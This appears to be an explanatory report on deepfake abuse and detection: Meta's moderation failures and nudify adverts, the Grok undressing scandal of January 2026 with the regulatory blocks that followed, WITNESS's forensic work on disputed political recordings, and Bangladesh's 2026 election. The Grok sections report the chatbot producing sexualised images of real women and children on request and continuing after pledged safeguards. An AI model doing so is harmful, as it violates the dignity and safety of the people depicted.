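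Some of the most dangerous images don't meet a platform's definition of sexual content. In Pakistan's Kohistan region, an 18-year-old woman's father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after a digitally altered photograph of her with a man went viral. Experts consulted by the Board said that, in some conservative communities, even a fully clothed image of a woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. Such images contain no nudity for Meta's software to detect. Meta prohibits unwanted manipulated images of private adults, but it generally requires the woman herself to report them.

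The Board's decisions give no case totals from either helpline, so these accounts show what can happen but not how often. Totals would also be hard to interpret, because women who expect the police to blame them, or who expect violence at home, have good reasons not to call. Low totals could reflect fear of reporting as easily as a lack of abuse. A rise could mean more abuse or more trust in the helpline.

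### Three workshops

People who work with victims across the region describe similar obstacles. *Deepfakes in the Global South* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2026) reports on three 2025 video workshops with 15 participants from Sri Lanka, 22 from India and 12 from Bangladesh. The participants included journalists, fact-checkers, lawyers, academics and feminist campaigners, and 60% were women.

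Each session lasted about three hours. Participants first tried to tell real images, recordings and videos from AI-made ones, then described cases they had encountered in their lives or work. Small groups then discussed a fictional crisis. In Bangladesh, it was a pornographic deepfake of a woman journalist spreading on Telegram and Facebook, and the groups had to work out what would happen when she contacted the police, a lawyer and a charity. Finally, participants designed remedies and voted on which were most urgent, feasible and relevant. Three researchers, each a specialist in one of the countries, analysed the transcripts and notes for common themes.

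Participants in all three countries said deepfakes disproportionately target women, particularly women in public life. The Bangladeshi workshop focused on this most. Participants there described sexual fakes and extortion as a routine way to harass journalists, activists and students, and said some victims had become suicidal. They thought queer people, indigenous women and rural women were more likely to be targeted and less likely to get help. A lawyer said several clients had brought evidence of deepfake abuse, but no law applied. The lawyer also had no contact at the platforms who could take a victim's complaint.

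Feminist groups in Bangladesh have filled some of this gap by giving victims legal referrals, emotional support and practical advice through encrypted channels, which participants considered safer than official reporting. Journalists and charities in Sri Lanka use personal contacts at the platforms to get the worst cases reviewed. This informal help works for people who know the right person, and it depends on a few organisations that could run out of money or staff.

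At the workshops, a Sri Lankan technologist also showed the group clearly manipulated political content in Sinhala that had stayed up for weeks despite several reports, while superficially similar material in English had disappeared within hours. An Indian fact-checker had sent a platform forensic evidence that election material was fake and received automated replies saying there wasn't enough evidence. These are individual cases involving political content, and participants probably remembered the worst failures best, so the examples don't establish that sexual images in Sinhala stay up longer than those in English.

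The sample was also limited because Gamage and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals, and most were city-based professionals. Rural women and people with little education, whom the participants thought most vulnerable, appear only in other people's accounts. The study is good evidence of the obstacles lawyers and campaigners encounter, but it doesn't show how many women face them.

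The participants ranked legal reform first and teaching people to recognise fakes second. Recognising fakes makes viewers less likely to be misled by the fake doctors and invented political speeches that the workshops also discussed, but it helps victims of sexual deepfakes much less. The Oversight Board rejected labels as a remedy for its two images because people are harmed when others see and share such pictures, even if everybody knows that they are fake. The Bangladeshi proposal to hold platforms liable when they fail to remove deepfakes addresses that harm more directly.

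### Adverts for nudify apps

Removal deals only with existing pictures, and Meta also adds to the supply by selling adverts for the apps that make them. In June 2025 it announced new technology to detect such adverts, after Indicator identified more than 10,000 of them. Thousands more ran afterwards, according to Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*.

Two groups counted the adverts again in 2026. The first was the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit that investigates large technology companies. For *Broken Promises*, published in July, it searched Meta's Ad Library and traced thousands of nudify adverts to GatherOne, one of Meta's main Chinese advertising agencies. *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (Purnell, 2026) put the number at about 7,600 in recent months. The advertised apps could make sexual videos as well as still images.

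*Instagram та Facebook запускали рекламу зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same story, reports Meta's response from Cindy Southworth, its head of women's safety policy. She said the company doesn't allow non-consensual intimate imagery or nudify apps and takes strong action against them, and that advertisers who break the rules can lose their adverts, pay financial penalties or have their accounts closed. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, said Meta appeared to be letting one of its leading Chinese partners off.

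The second count, Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, was published on 3 September and found at least 11,000 nudify adverts since the start of the year. At least 5,909 of them, more than half, matched website addresses and publishers that Indicator's journalists had already reported to Meta.

That comparison is the most damaging finding in either audit. New nudify adverts can be hard to detect, because the maker may describe the app as a harmless photo editor. Blocking an address that a journalist has already sent to the platform takes a list and a text search, and it works in any language. A blocklist wouldn't have prevented all 5,909 adverts, because some advertisers would have moved to new addresses, but it would have made the adverts harder to run. In GatherOne's case, Meta also has little excuse for not knowing who placed the adverts, because it had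 authorised GatherOne.

The two totals probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. Both are minimums, because the researchers could count only the adverts they found. Neither measures how many people went on to use an app, or how many of those users were in South Asia. Indicator says the adverts reached millions of people, but researchers in India, like those in Nigeria, lack local reach figures.

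A further investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, from September, found adverts that themselves contained apparent AI-made sexual images of children, some of which used photographs of real children. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, wrote to Meta the next day. According to Chiu (2026), there were 332 such adverts, of which 298 led to AI image or video apps. The investigators had confirmed that 182 of the adverts led to apps that could nudify a photograph. The adverts reached more than 29,000 people. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026), Meta had removed about half of them by 1 September and took down the rest after it was alerted.

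The political pressure over these adverts came from the United States. In August, before the larger count appeared, Senator Mark Warner wrote to Mark Zuckerberg demanding detailed answers on how Meta had repeatedly let sexual adverts through and what it was doing about them. He also complained about the role of Meta's Chinese partners (Warner, 2026). Women in Dhaka and Lahore will benefit too if Meta responds by removing the adverts everywhere, but if it blocks them only for American users, advertisers could shift their spending to other countries, as happened with Taiwan's scam adverts.

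### A councillor in Scotland

Reports to Meta may go unread even where regulation is strong and the language is common. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland, in which she appeared to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another user reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta's systems didn't send either report to a human, and nobody reviewed the appeals.

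The same failure as in the Indian case happened here in English, so a shortage of moderators who read the language can't be the whole explanation. But the comparison is limited because this video wasn't sexual. Britain's 48-hour deadline for platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery therefore didn't apply.

Meta defended its decision once the Board took the case. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company removes unwanted manipulated images of private adults but not those of adult public figures. Meta also thought that the video accused only some refugees of crimes and seemed to be a joke. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* adds that Meta cited low engagement as a reason not to label the video as AI-made. The post had drawn just over 5,000 views, which could be a lot for a local councillor.

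On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech against refugees, although a minority disagreed. It accepted that the bullying rules protect politicians less than private people, so the councillor got the fake removed because of its insult to refugees rather than its harm to the councillor.

The Board also overruled Meta that day over a video of a young Muslim woman who had given a news interview as a volunteer for a women's health campaign. Somebody had altered the footage so that she appeared to claim a new official health job and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that the company left the video up because its rule on manipulated images doesn't cover fabricated actions. Meta promised to carry out the ruling within seven days.

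The Board called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", and Meta had 60 days to answer nine recommendations from the two cases (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The orders to remove the videos are binding, but the recommendations aren't. For now, Meta's rules can leave a local politician unprotected. She is too public for the protection that private adults get, and she may not be famous enough for the press coverage that put the American celebrity's image in the bank.

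## Grok's undressing images in January 2026 and the country-by-country response

In January 2026, users of X turned the chatbot Grok into a nudify tool. Grok's developer, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also owned X, so a single group had built the model, made the app and run the platform where the images spread. X therefore could not say that other companies had built the tool, as Meta could when it ran adverts for nudify apps.

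Grok has a public account on X that answers users' requests. In late December 2025, people began asking it to edit real photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or changing their poses, and the account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traces the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points instead to "spicy mode", a setting for sexual content in Grok's image and video generators. That setting may explain why the requests worked, but Musk's post explains the timing better.

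### Counting the images

Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images from the first week of January, one to pick out pictures of women and the other to detect whether they were sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by eye and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk once sued, got a higher figure from a random sample of 20,000 images. AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. The group counted men and children as well as women, and included anyone in underwear or swimwear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's results.

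AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on 5 January, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Together, these figures suggest that about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times's 41%.

These totals don't measure how many women Grok undressed against their will. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures made from a text description alone. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves.

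The figure for children is less certain. The Center estimated more than 23,000 sexualised images of children by scaling up from 101 in its sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and software can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding, because the number is an estimate and the Center's definition includes images of children in swimwear that may not meet the legal standard.

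The targets included actresses, musicians and influencers, but also women who seemed to be ordinary X users. AI Forensics found public figures in only 6% of the images it analyzed, and about a third of those were political figures. None of the three counts covers where the women lived, so they can't show whether Grok's users targeted women in low-coverage markets more or less than women elsewhere.

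### Notices, blocks and investigations

In early January India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice about its due diligence duties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026). Indian law shields platforms from liability for what their users post only while they carry out those duties. India didn't block the service, and its officials said that X "accepted its mistake" and promised stronger safeguards, as quoted in BABL AI's *Ofcom Opens Probe into X as Global Regulators Move Against Grok*.

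Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical measures to prevent images that might break Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene material online. X replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly about how users could report images. The regulator decided that this didn't address the risks in Grok's design, and on 11 January it ordered a temporary block on Grok, as Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reports.

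Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before. The national news agency, ANTARA (2026), reported that the communications ministry acted under Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which lets it cut off services that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry also summoned X to explain how it would prevent further misuse. According to the legal news site Literasi Hukum, officials had found that Grok lacked adequate settings to stop users making pornography from real photographs. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, while the two governments blamed the tool as well as its users.

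Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines probably moved first because their officials already had the legal powers and technical means. All three had blocked or restricted websites before, over pornography, gambling or illegal sales. Religious conservatism alone doesn't seem to explain their response. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, notes that other conservative societies with similar problems did much less.

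Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom must ask a court to have a site blocked, and the court may order internet providers to block it only where this is proportionate and would prevent significant harm.

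California's attorney general was also investigating xAI by the time X announced new restrictions on 14 January. The Philippines announced a ban the next day, and its telecommunications regulator carried it out within 24 hours, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026). Officials relied on a 2009 child pornography law and a 2012 cybercrime law, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*.

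The European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act in late January. National regulators in the EU can't enforce the Act over the same suspected breaches while the Commission is handling them, as the law firm RPC notes in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*.

### Where X's restriction applied

X had first tried to limit the damage on 8 or 9 January by restricting image requests to paying users. The technology site TechSpot found that this only stopped free users from asking Grok publicly in a reply. They could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in the app.

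Early reports differ on the second restriction. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, an Associated Press story (Kurtenbach, 2026), describes a ban on editing that applies only where it is illegal. The German broadcaster DW quotes X's statement, which has two parts. The first stops the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" and contains no geographical limit. The second is a geoblock that stops image generation of real people in bikinis or underwear for users "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a summary in an AI newsletter, describes the terms the same way as DW.

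The two parts also covered different ways of reaching Grok.

| Way of using Grok | Editing a photo to put a real person in revealing clothing | Generating an image of a real person in such clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Blocked everywhere | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok built into X | Not named in the editing ban | Blocked where illegal |
| Grok's own app and website | Not covered | Not covered |

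The ban on editing matters most to women who aren't famous. An image model can draw a film star from her name because its training data includes many pictures of her, but it needs a photograph to make a fake of a student in Dhaka. The geoblock on generating images therefore mainly protects celebrities and politicians, unless X counts editing as generating. The student got the same protection from Grok's public account as a woman in London did, even though Bangladesh's government had done nothing. Pressure from a few governments apparently helped people elsewhere, whereas Taiwan's advertising law had moved scams to other countries.

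X's geoblock depends on local law, so people whose country has no law against these images also lack this technical safeguard, like the clients of the Bangladeshi lawyer at Gamage and colleagues' workshop. X also has to decide what each country's law covers, which is difficult because a ban on sharing fake nudes may not cover making a picture of someone in a bikini. X named Britain as one place where the geoblock applies.

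A good law in her own country doesn't fully protect a woman, because a geoblock normally depends on where the user is. If a man in a country without a relevant law asks Grok for a picture of a Filipina actress in her underwear, Philippine law doesn't trigger the block, and her neighbours can see the picture once he posts it on X.

There is a reasonable case for varying some safeguards by country. If one worldwide rule had to satisfy every government, the strictest pornography law would decide what adults everywhere could make. But that argument is much weaker for sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them, and X's ban on editing shows that it could apply a rule everywhere. Tying rules to local law also helps countries with few police, because they can get a safeguard by passing a law, without having to catch anyone, provided X takes the law seriously.

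### Whether the restriction held

On 15 January, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that Grok was still undressing people in images. A week later, Conger and her colleagues found that Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still sexualised people when users said the subjects hadn't consented. The article doesn't date Reuters' tests, so they may reflect how Grok behaved months earlier.

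Testing the geoblock requires comparing the same request across countries, and none of these reports does that. Ofcom could have learned more from its behavioural audit, which Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists among the steps in the investigation. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers were to try out X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. Ofcom's case page, updated on 14 October, contains no findings from the audit.

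The page does describe one change that X made because of the investigation. Ofcom had found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and the company fixed this. But Ofcom says the flaw wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has since narrowed its case to illegal content and complaints. Nine months after opening the investigation, it was still gathering evidence and had promised another update before the end of the year.

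Ofcom also decided in February that xAI, which built Grok and owned X, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so the investigation concerns X as a platform. In July, Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI itself to build permanent safeguards into Grok, in a case that tests whether an AI company is liable for what its model produces, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

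The European Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the scandal, for breaking transparency rules. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's proposed fixes for those breaches.

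Vergnolle argues that the Commission already has enough to act on. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report each year on the risks their services create, and X's three reports never mention Grok. One of them rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, first reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety team for most of 2025. By one estimate, the chatbot had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year. A team that small leaves everyone poorly protected, including Americans. An EU ban on AI nudification tools began to apply in the week of her article. She doubts that new rules will achieve much if regulators don't enforce the old ones.

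### Blocking as leverage

X responded to the Southeast Asian governments far sooner than the Europeans got a decision. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports the decision followed a meeting with X's representatives, who confirmed the required safeguards were in place. The Philippines said on 21 January it would restore access. Indonesia began restoring it at the start of February, about three weeks after its block, after X sent a letter promising technical safeguards and limits on some features, according to ANTARA.

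Events in Malaysia are the best evidence that blocking helped. X answered two formal notices by describing its reporting tools, and it met the government and confirmed safeguards only after the block. But X had announced its worldwide ban on editing before that meeting, so it may have promised Malaysia only what it had already built. The paid-users rule came before any country had blocked Grok. By 14 January Ofcom and California were also investigating, and the possible British fine alone was a serious threat. Unlike in the case of Meta and Taiwan, no leaked documents show which of these pressures mattered most to X.

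The Philippines seems to have got the most extensive promises. An official said that the platform would "no longer use any content manipulation", and xAI promised to exclude pornography entirely. Taken literally, the official's statement means Grok would no longer edit photographs there at all. The Sun Daily's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk’s Grok AI after content changes* (2026) describes the changes as "for the local market", so women in neighbouring countries wouldn't necessarily benefit. India got a promise of better safeguards without blocking anything, though few countries have as many users to give them bargaining power.

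All three governments restored access based largely on what X or xAI told them. They said they would keep monitoring Grok, and Indonesia threatened to block it again if X broke its promises. A small regulator can realistically check Grok without hiring moderators or reading millions of posts. A few officials with ordinary accounts can send it the same requests every month and record its responses. Ofcom's audit used much the same method.

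The blocks probably did less to protect women than the announcements implied. An internet provider can cut off Grok's website and app, but it can't block Grok's X account without blocking all of X. Unless X switched the account off for Malaysians, they could still see the images it posted. Users in other countries could still make fakes of Malaysian women. Trajano also warns that bans can push people towards workarounds or less regulated services.

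Users lost access to a general-purpose chatbot for between several days and about three weeks, even for uses unrelated to sexual images. That disruption was worth it if the block led to lasting safeguards, but not if X would have added them anyway. The longer-term harm is harder to measure. Indonesia's regulation lets the ministry cut off a service without first going to court, which is why it could act so quickly, and a government could use the same power against a service that carries criticism of it.

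## Political deepfakes that journalists sent to WITNESS for checking

It is harder to tell whether a leaked phone call in which a minister seems to admit to corruption is fake than it was with Grok's images, which users had asked for in public. A newsroom may ruin an innocent politician by publishing a fake recording, or protect a guilty one by rejecting a genuine recording.

Since March 2023 WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The Force passes suspect recordings and images from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups to unpaid forensic experts. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* explains that local reporters rarely had access to such experts, and that the detection tools they could get were unreliable and hard to interpret.

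### From a newsroom to the experts

Newsrooms apply through an online form. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, the Force has limited capacity and favours fact-checkers and local journalists who lack good tools over newspapers like the New York Times. At the time, it had about 40 experts in 15 teams, specialising in areas such as audio, video or local context. In its first year, the Force looked at dozens of clips and chose six for deeper investigation, four of them audio. Project manager shirin anlen told GIJN that audio is easier to fake than video and has no faces in which to spot glitches.

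Several teams may examine the same file, each with its own software and judgement. Teams can also decline a file. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a video that purported to show the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine. The picture was too poor for the tools, and some of the Force's experts don't accept files like that. When the experts do reach a view, WITNESS rewrites it in plain language, explains what may have weakened the result, and leaves the newsroom to decide what to publish.

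WITNESS calls its help "timely" but gives no turnaround time. The TRIED report draws on just over 40 cases from the Force's first two years, or about two a month. The Force may have handled more, but a group this size can't check everything that circulates before an election.

### Three opinions on a minister's voice

A case from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu best shows how the Force handles disagreement. In April 2023 the state leader of the BJP, India's ruling party, released two recordings that he said were of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. In the first, a noisy 26-second clip, a voice accused members of Thiagarajan's own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer 56-second clip, the voice disparaged the party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan called the first clip "machine-generated" and blamed the second on a "blackmail gang". The Force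 had three teams test both clips for Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023).

A team at the University of Naples Federico II compared the voice in each clip with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's real speech from YouTube. The method treats a clip as genuine if its distance from the real speech stays below a threshold. The second clip stayed below the threshold throughout. The first started below it but later rose above it, which could mean that somebody had altered the later part or that the clip was noisy.

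Two detection companies, DeepMedia and Reality Defender, checked the clips using their own software and human listeners. DeepMedia's tool rated the second clip authentic with 87% confidence, but the company could not reach a conclusion on the first. Reality Defender thought the second clip was probably authentic and the first "very likely fake", partly because some words dropped out as if voice-conversion software had failed to pick them up.

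Rest of World printed all three opinions with their reasons rather than combining them into one verdict. This was right, because two teams' uncertainty doesn't negate a third team's confident finding. Readers learned that Thiagarajan's denial of the second clip was probably false and that nobody could settle whether the first was real. The results appeared in May at the earliest, weeks after the clips. By then, Thiagarajan had published his own analysis of the first clip, and the BJP leader had promised to release more files.

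### Five failures

*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025), an article in Tech Policy Press, uses examples from countries with very different levels of protection.

In Cambodia, a leaked clip that spread quickly seemed to capture a former prime minister ordering an assassination. Some tools couldn't process it because they didn't support Khmer, the national language, and background noise and heavy compression interfered with others. Tools also returned uncertain results on a suspected deepfake video of a Ghanaian politician, partly because of compression and partly because of his darker skin. The article gives no final verdict on either clip. A tool may also return a wrong result with high confidence. In the TRIED report, a team's software flagged an audio recording of Ghana's president as fake before the last general election, and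 the team's human experts recognised the mistake.

The Sudanese case was a walkie-talkie transmission in which military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. Radio speech has different frequencies from the recordings that developers use to train detectors, so the tools returned low-confidence results. The analysts thought a bad answer would be worse than none, so they did not conclude whether the recording was authentic.

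In Mexico, a viral image showed President López Obrador posing with the drug lord El Chapo. Journalists ran it and what seemed to be the original photograph through several free detectors and got contradictory answers. One detector flagged the original as manipulated. The Force's more advanced tools then showed conclusively that the viral image was altered. The obstacle was the journalists' lack of access to good tools, rather than the language or a lack of technology.

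The fourth image, which had become a meme, showed a Ukrainian soldier who had lost several limbs. Pro-Russian accounts were using it to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. Detection tools disagreed about the image, so the teams traced related accounts and looked for images in a similar style, and concluded that the photograph was authentic. What the accounts said about it was false, but no detection tool can check such claims.

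### A real speech called a fake

The fifth failure involved a genuine video. During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's vice-presidential candidate, told small-scale miners that the government would return all the excavators it had seized from them. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, so the promise caused an uproar. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing on WITNESS's blog, say that his campaign quickly dismissed the video as doctored.

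A sign language interpreter had stood beside him on stage, so the television station GHOne asked two other interpreters what the signs meant, but their answers differed. Journalists also compared several videos of the speech shot from different angles, and his words were the same in all of them. The campaign still didn't back down, and GHOne sent the footage to the Force. Four teams examined it, two of them with detection tools, and none found evidence of AI manipulation. The campaign made no further comment.

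A newsroom finds it harder to show that a recording is genuine than to show that it is fake. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a clip is equally likely to be either, and that a tool flags 70% of fakes and 5% of genuine clips. A flag raises the chance that the clip is fake from 50% to 93%. If the tool doesn't flag the clip, the chance that it is genuine rises only to 76%, because the tool misses three fakes in ten. If compression cuts the share of fakes that the tool catches to 40%, an unflagged clip has only a 61% chance of being genuine.

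In the Ghanaian case the teams therefore relied heavily on another argument, that AI couldn't yet produce full-body fakes from several angles with the lips, sound and hands in sync. DeepMedia had reasoned similarly about Thiagarajan's second clip, saying that speech software would struggle to produce convincing English in his southern Indian accent. These arguments were good when the experts made them, but they weaken as AI improves. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes how, by the end of 2025, Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate longer scenes with matching speech and movement. The Ghanaian videos' other strength should last longer. If several people who don't know each other filmed the same speech, a forger would have had to fake all their videos and get each of them to post one.

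According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, a third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024 involved politicians who falsely claimed that authentic material was AI-generated. That share may not hold for all disputed recordings, because journalists send the Force their hardest cases, including false denials that a newsroom can't disprove alone. Still, the tactic was common enough to take up much of the Force's time.

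A politician doesn't need AI to dismiss real reporting as fake. Ghanaian newsrooms publish "news cards", graphics with a headline and a logo, and during the campaign they stamped "FAKE NEWS" on forged ones. Party supporters then put the same stamp on real cards they disliked. GHOne responded by attaching audio of what the politician said to its cards, which made it harder to deny.

### Recordings of recordings

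The Force's 2025 cases show how badly a file can be degraded before it reaches an expert. In Bolivia, someone leaked a WhatsApp conversation in which the former president Evo Morales allegedly planned to disrupt the elections. The experts received a recording of the leak playing on another device. A clip of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran was a recording of security camera footage on a monitor. Re-recording removes the traces that detectors look for. The Tehran footage was also hard to check because many detectors analyse faces, so they are of little use on an explosion.

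Some cases required human expertise as well as detection software. A native Spanish speaker with training in linguistics used the rhythm and grammar of a recording of Morales to help confirm that it was authentic. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video that prosecutors were using as evidence against protesters. The experts found that the tool had reacted to blurring and a red circle added to highlight a detail. If a court had accepted the tool's output, it might have thrown out genuine evidence.

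In another Georgian case, a senior clergyman seemed to withdraw his support for the protests in a leaked call. Fact-checkers asked the Force whether the audio was AI-generated and whether the speaker was really him, since a human impersonator would leave no trace of AI. Voice comparison can help answer the second question, but it needs plenty of genuine speech, so it is more useful for ministers than for village mayors. The TRIED report mentions a Venezuelan journalist for whom too few samples existed.

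The detection tools had too little training data for recordings in Khmer and Libyan Arabic. Several experts also said they couldn't tell whether a result was a false positive or a false negative because they didn't know the language.

Newsrooms can also overstate how certain a finding is. During India's 2024 election, the fact-checking site Logically Facts concluded that a phone call between the politician Swati Maliwal and a YouTuber was "conclusively fake". One tool had given a high-confidence result, but WITNESS itself, drawing on DeepMedia's software, said there was significant evidence of AI manipulation "in some form".

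### Bangladesh in February 2026

Bangladesh voted on 12 February 2026, for the first time since an uprising toppled Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) won by a landslide over its main rival, the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Hasina's party, the Awami League, could not run. The published deepfake counts come from local fact-checkers and journalists and measure different things.

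| Who counted | What they counted | Total | AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raso | Political falsehoods that nine fact-checking groups debunked, 11 December to 20 February | 1,185 | 150 (13%) |
| The Daily Star | Disinformation posts from a watchlist of 615 Facebook pages and profiles, mid-December to mid-January | 220 | 58 (26%) |
| Abrar and Islam | AI videos from 21 Facebook pages and linked accounts, 1 to 15 January | Over 800 | All |

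The broadest study is *2026 election misinformation trends*, by Raso for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab. Of the 1,185 falsehoods it covers, 528 were about the election, and about 12% of those involved AI. Over half were graphic cards imitating real news outlets, which anyone can make in an ordinary image editor. Others were old or unrelated footage with a false caption. One video supposedly showed the army catching a man as he fled with a ballot box, but it was old footage of a security drill.

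A detection tool wouldn't help with most of these cases. A reporter can check a forged card by looking at the outlet's own page. If she runs the drill video through a detector, a correct result would show that AI didn't make it, which could make the false caption more believable.

The two methods sometimes spread the same false claim. Raso describes a forged card on which the Jamaat leader threatened to send Hindus to India if they didn't vote for his party. An AFP report published in The Star, *'Flood' of disinformation ahead of Bangladesh election* (2026), describes an AI video in which a Hindu woman makes much the same allegation. The claim could spread without AI, but the video made it appear to come from a witness.

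AI mattered more in a few cases where the fake showed a real person. On election day, videos falsely showed two independent candidates withdrawing and asking people to vote for a rival. An earlier picture showed a student leader having tea with the man alleged to have just shot Osman Hadi, an activist who later died. The fact-checking group FactWatch found that the picture was AI-generated, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026).

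Most of the videos in the third count showed invented police officers, shopkeepers and children endorsing a party, as Abrar and Islam describe in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*. These were not deepfakes in the strict sense, because they didn't imitate real people, so there were no real voices to compare them with. They did have one visible flaw, a cut to a new scene every eight seconds, probably because the software could only generate short clips.

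Platforms appear to do little moderation in Bangladesh. They promise to label AI-made material, but 60% of the 576 Facebook videos, 94% of the 181 YouTube videos and all 50 TikTok videos had no label. Facebook showed its label only in the main app, so people using a browser or Facebook Lite, the version for cheap phones and slow connections, never saw it. The law was also weak. A Supreme Court lawyer told Abrar and Islam that the election code's ban on AI used with "dishonest intent" was too vague.

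Speed was the other difficulty. Bangladesh bans campaigning in the 48 hours before polls open, and fact-checkers recorded 95 false claims about the election in that time, compared with 11 or 12 a day during the campaign. Only 11 items from the final 48 hours involved AI, and forgers seem to have preferred simpler methods when they had little time. At two cases a month, the Force would have needed more than five months to check even those 11.

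### What is known about voters

Nobody has measured whether the fakes changed votes in Bangladesh. Global Voices counted 72 AI-manipulated items, of which 47 targeted the BNP, and the BNP won easily. Its win is weak evidence that the fakes failed, because the party might have won by more without them, and the leading party naturally attracts the most attacks. The 47 also seem to include flattering pictures, such as one of the party's leader, Tarique Rahman, digging a field with a constituent.

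Engagement figures don't settle the question either. The 220 posts that The Daily Star analysed, which mix AI with cruder methods, drew more than 2 million likes, comments and shares within a day, according to Dawn's *Bangladesh election* (2026), which republished the analysis. Posts from pages that seemed to support Jamaat received about 90% of that engagement, yet Jamaat lost. Abrar and Islam found comments thanking the invented voters, which suggests that some viewers thought they were real. But Chatham House's *Bangladesh election reveals a transformed political landscape* (2026) describes widespread use of bots to post comments, so bots may have written some of the thanks.

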